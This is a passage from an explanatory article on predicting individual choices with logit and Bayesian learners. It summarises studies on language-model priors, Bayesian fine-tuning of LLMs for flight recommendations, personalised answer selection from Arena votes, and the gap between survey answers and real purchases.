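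| Three cars (China) | 12 | 44% → 54% | 1.15 → 1.01 | 51% → 55% | 0.99 → 0.92 |
| Petrol or electric car (US) | 3 | 54% → 73% | 0.69 → 0.55 | 66% → 79% | 0.63 → 0.46 |
| Two beers or neither (US) | 5 | 48% → 74% | 1.05 → 0.67 | 46% → 78% | 1.04 → 0.58 |
| Two credit cards | 11 | 63% → 71% | 0.67 → 0.59 | 74% → 78% | 0.55 → 0.48 |

The logit learner improved on every data set, often after only a few choices. The large gains for London and for beer are probably partly due to habit. Someone who drove on three trips will probably drive on the fourth, and someone who turned down every beer will probably turn down the next one.

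The Chinese car buyers were much harder to predict than the American ones, although both groups answered the same survey. After 12 choices, even with the population prior, the learner typically assigned a probability of about 40% to the option a Chinese buyer picked, compared with 33% for guessing at random. The Chinese buyers' choices may have been noisier, or their preferences may have fitted a linear utility function less well. The survey would have needed repeated questions to separate these explanations.

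A learner that started with no information, using a prior centred on zero for every weight, had an accuracy before the first choice of only 26% for the Swiss travellers and 22% for the Londoners, which is worse than random guessing. Under this prior, a long journey is as likely to be good as bad, so the learner favours options with extreme attributes because they have the best chance of ranking first. On the London, electric car and beer data, one revealed choice was enough for this learner to match the accuracy of the one that started from the language model's estimates.

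The population prior also helped the learner generalise from each choice, because it included how people's weights vary together. If people who care about a low interest rate also tend to care about annual fees, a choice that reveals one preference is evidence about the other. Adding this information to the language model's estimates raised accuracy on credit cards after 11 choices from 71% to 78%, the same as with the full population prior.

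They also asked the language model for uncertainty ranges, which were far too narrow. With these ranges as the prior for the Swiss travellers, accuracy after six choices was 70%, close to the 72% in the table, but log-loss was 0.84 instead of 0.62, so accuracy alone would not have shown most of the harm.

Finally, the researchers gave the same language model each person's description and past choices and asked it to predict the hidden choices directly. Its predictions were never significantly more accurate than those of the logit learner with the language-model prior. On four of the data sets, it fell further behind as choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points. The model was Qwen3-32B, which is fairly small, and its reasoning mode was switched off, so a stronger model might do better.

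The learner used the logit model in every condition with Bayesian updating. The results therefore show that a logit learner can predict real people's choices well enough to be useful, but not that it predicts them better than a constant-noise or noiseless learner would.

### Guessing which flight a person will pick

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of the noiseless model, with different people. An assistant had five rounds to learn what a traveller wanted. In each round it received descriptions of three flights (departure time, duration, number of stops and price), recommended one, and was then told which one the traveller preferred. After each round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of three flights.

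Each simulated traveller had a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each attribute. Excluding the case where every weight is zero, there were 624 possible travellers. They always picked the flight with the highest utility. The benchmark was a Bayesian program that started with a uniform prior over the possible travellers and ruled out any whose preferences contradicted a pick. It correctly predicted 58% of the new choices after one round and 81% after five.

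Language models did much worse, and most hardly improved after the first round. The researchers then trained three of the smaller ones in two different ways. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the correct flight, and the other from conversations in which it made the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones. Accuracy on new sets after five rounds was:

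| Language model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round often depends on preferences the traveller has not yet revealed, so the model cannot learn from it how to reason from what it has seen. The Bayesian program's guess is the best conclusion from the evidence so far. Random mistakes did not have the same benefit, and Gemma reached only 45% when it learned from correct answers after 40% of them had been replaced by random wrong ones.

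The researchers then recruited 500 people to act as travellers. Each person rated how much they cared about each attribute and picked a flight from each of five sets. The Bayesian program and the language models trained on its guesses both predicted these people's choices less accurately than the simulated travellers' choices, but the language models did better than the program.

People's picks matched their own ratings only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking. Some of the mismatches may not be mistakes, because the ratings can miss how people trade one feature against another. Someone who strongly prefers both cheap and short flights gets the same weight on price and duration, even if they would happily pay £300 to save an hour. The mismatches are still a serious problem for a program that permanently rules out preferences after a single contrary pick.

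The Bayesian program was also at a disadvantage because its uniform prior treated a preference for expensive flights as just as likely as a preference for cheap ones, while most of the real travellers preferred cheap flights. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) note in their summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, that untrained language models often default to assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This is a good guess for real people, and the untrained models did well from the start, although they still did not learn from the travellers' picks.

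A further simulation suggests that noise partly explains the Bayesian program's poor predictions. Qiu and colleagues had simulated travellers pick a wrong flight at a fixed rate, as in the constant-noise model. At error rates between 10% and 60%, Gemma trained on the program's guesses predicted their choices better than the program did, even though the program's prior was correct. The program assumed that people never err, and the study did not include a Bayesian program that allowed for noise, though the researchers present the result as an advantage of language models over explicit Bayesian programs. A better prior and a parameter for noise might have removed much of the gap.

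Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of the trained models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. Their simulated travellers again always picked the best flight, except in two test sets where one or three of the picks were random. Gemma trained on the Bayesian program's guesses made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for Gemma trained on correct answers. One random pick did not significantly change this agreement, but three reduced it. When the version trained on the program's guesses disagreed with the program, it usually favoured the program's second choice.

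These figures measure agreement with the program, not with a person. A model that agreed perfectly with a noiseless program would make the same mistakes as the program after a random pick.

### Comparing response models on the same people

None of these studies fits the three response models to the same people's choices from recommended sets and compares their predictions. The nearest comparison is in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which used 1,812 human judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour was better. There, adding a constant chance of a random answer to the logit model did not improve its predictions.

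This is evidence against a large lapse rate in that group, but including a lapse rate in the model could still help. It mainly keeps a single slip from badly distorting the estimate for a person who has made only a dozen picks. That benefit would hardly show up in a test that averages over many people's answers.

The study improved its predictions by changing what it assumed people compare. The usual model assumes they compare the total reward collected along the way. The alternative assumes they compare how far each behaviour fell short of the best decisions available. Suppose one car is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another scrapes the wall and escapes. The first has the higher total so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. A better model of people's errors can't correct for a utility function that leaves out something they care about.

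Comparing the response models directly would be easy because the seven data sets in *Agentic-Priors* are public and the response model is one line of code. A researcher could estimate β, γ and a lapse rate from the people outside the test group, then run the same test with each model. The noiseless model would need a small correction to avoid an infinite log-loss. The study already used one for the language model's direct predictions, giving a uniform guess 0.1% of the weight, which limits the loss on any set of three to about 8.

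The differences between response models may be small. In the tests on gambles, the best noise model raised the probability of people's actual choices by a relative 3% or so, which lowers log-loss by about 0.03. In the table of seven data sets, replacing the language-model prior with the population prior lowered log-loss by 0.06 to 0.13 even after the last revealed choice. If the same holds for flats, a website with little data on each student would gain more from a good prior than from a better response model.

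### Predicted gains from personal tastes

Fradkin and colleagues fitted a mixed logit model to votes on Arena, a site for comparing AI answers, and tested it on 12,921 held-out votes. The model bases each answer's utility on its accuracy, its style and the AI model that wrote it.

On the test votes, the mixed logit gave the actual outcome a typical probability of about 40.0%, compared with 39.3% for an ordinary logit with the same kinds of attribute (both counting a tie as half a vote for each answer). The improvement is small because the model predicts each vote without any information about that voter's tastes. Knowing that some people like tables and others hate them helps little if you don't know which kind of person is voting.

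Choosing among several models' answers could help much more once a system knows the person. The researchers calculated how often users would prefer the chosen answer to the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on average among the ten they compared. The best of the ten models' answers for the average user would win 54% of the time, rising to 65% if the system also knew the user's tastes. Part of this gain comes from having ten answers to pick from, since picking among ten Gemini answers to the same prompt would win 61%.

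A real system would have to learn these tastes. A simulated system showed each user two answers, the one it rated best for them and one from a randomly chosen other model, and used Bayes' rule to update its estimate of their tastes from their choice. After ten choices, it had closed 29% of the gap between knowing only the prompt and also knowing the user's tastes. After forty, it had closed 58%, for a win rate of 60%.

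These win rates are predictions about simulated users, and the study collected no new votes. The researchers drew the users' tastes from the fitted distribution and had them follow the logit model exactly. They also assumed that a person's tastes stay the same across prompts, which they could not confirm because the data rarely link several votes to one person. If someone wants a table on Monday and plain prose on Tuesday, that change may appear in the model as a difference between two people. The true gain from learning someone's tastes would then be smaller than predicted.

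### Questionnaires that adapt to the answers

In all the human data above, the learner did not choose the sets people saw. The surveys used sets designed in advance, and Arena pairs its models at random. A website that chooses its own sets might need fewer of them to learn a person's utilities.

Market researchers have long used a version of this idea called adaptive conjoint analysis. People choose between products described by their attributes, and their earlier answers determine the next set they see. A fair test would randomly assign people to an adaptive or a fixed questionnaire of the same length, then ask both groups to choose from the same new sets.

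Scoring the adaptive program on its own questions would be unfair, because good questions tend to offer options that the person values almost equally. For the student with w = 0.55 and γ = 10, predictions made with the exact value of w would be correct only 59% of the time for the choice between x2 and x4, but 92% of the time for the choice between x2 and x3.

### New options and real purchases

Predicting a choice held out from the same survey is the easiest kind of transfer. The options are new, but their attributes, the layout and the person's mood are much the same. The same task arises when a website shows a student another set of flats from its list.

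Choices among new kinds of option are harder to predict. Qiu and colleagues tested models trained on flight choices on two other tasks. Gemma reached 66% accuracy on hotels, against 81% for the Bayesian program, and 73% on shopping for real products. The models carried over the skill of learning from choices, but they learned each simulated customer's tastes afresh from hotel or product choices. The study therefore did not test whether a person's flight choices predict which hotel they will book.

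McFadden's forecast for the BART railway is better evidence of this kind of transfer, because it used commuters' existing trips to predict the use of a railway that had not opened. But it predicted shares for a whole population, and errors about individuals can cancel out in those shares.

Predictions can be unreliable even for familiar attributes if new options have much more of them. In another simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, answers that Gemini tailored to each user's tastes beat its ordinary answers 68% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the gain in utility, but only 4% of the answers used for the original estimates contained a link, and the fitted model adds utility for a link whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, the win rate would fall to 61%. A housing website would run a similar risk if it estimated the value of a balcony from a few flats and then filled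 the page with flats that have one.

Predicting purchases from survey answers is harder still, because people don't have to pay for what they choose in a survey. Six of the seven data sets in *Agentic-Priors* record hypothetical choices. The seventh, from London, records real trips, but the study used them to predict other real trips, so it never tested whether hypothetical choices predict real ones. The London travellers also did not choose from a displayed set. The data set's creators had to reconstruct the time and cost of the journeys that people did not make, and some travellers may never have considered those journeys.

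Moving from survey answers to real choices could change the noise, the weights or both. Suppose a student's survey answers give a sharpness γ of 0.02 per £1 of monthly rent. The logit model then predicts that, when two flats differ in value by £100, the student will pick the better one 88% of the time. If things the survey left out, such as a rude landlord or a friend next door, halve the sharpness in real choices, the student will pick it only 73% of the time. The model still ranks the flats correctly but overstates how often the student will pick the better one, and a few real choices are enough to correct γ. If the student cares more about rent once the money is real, the ranking may be wrong, and the website has to learn the weights again from what people actually rent.
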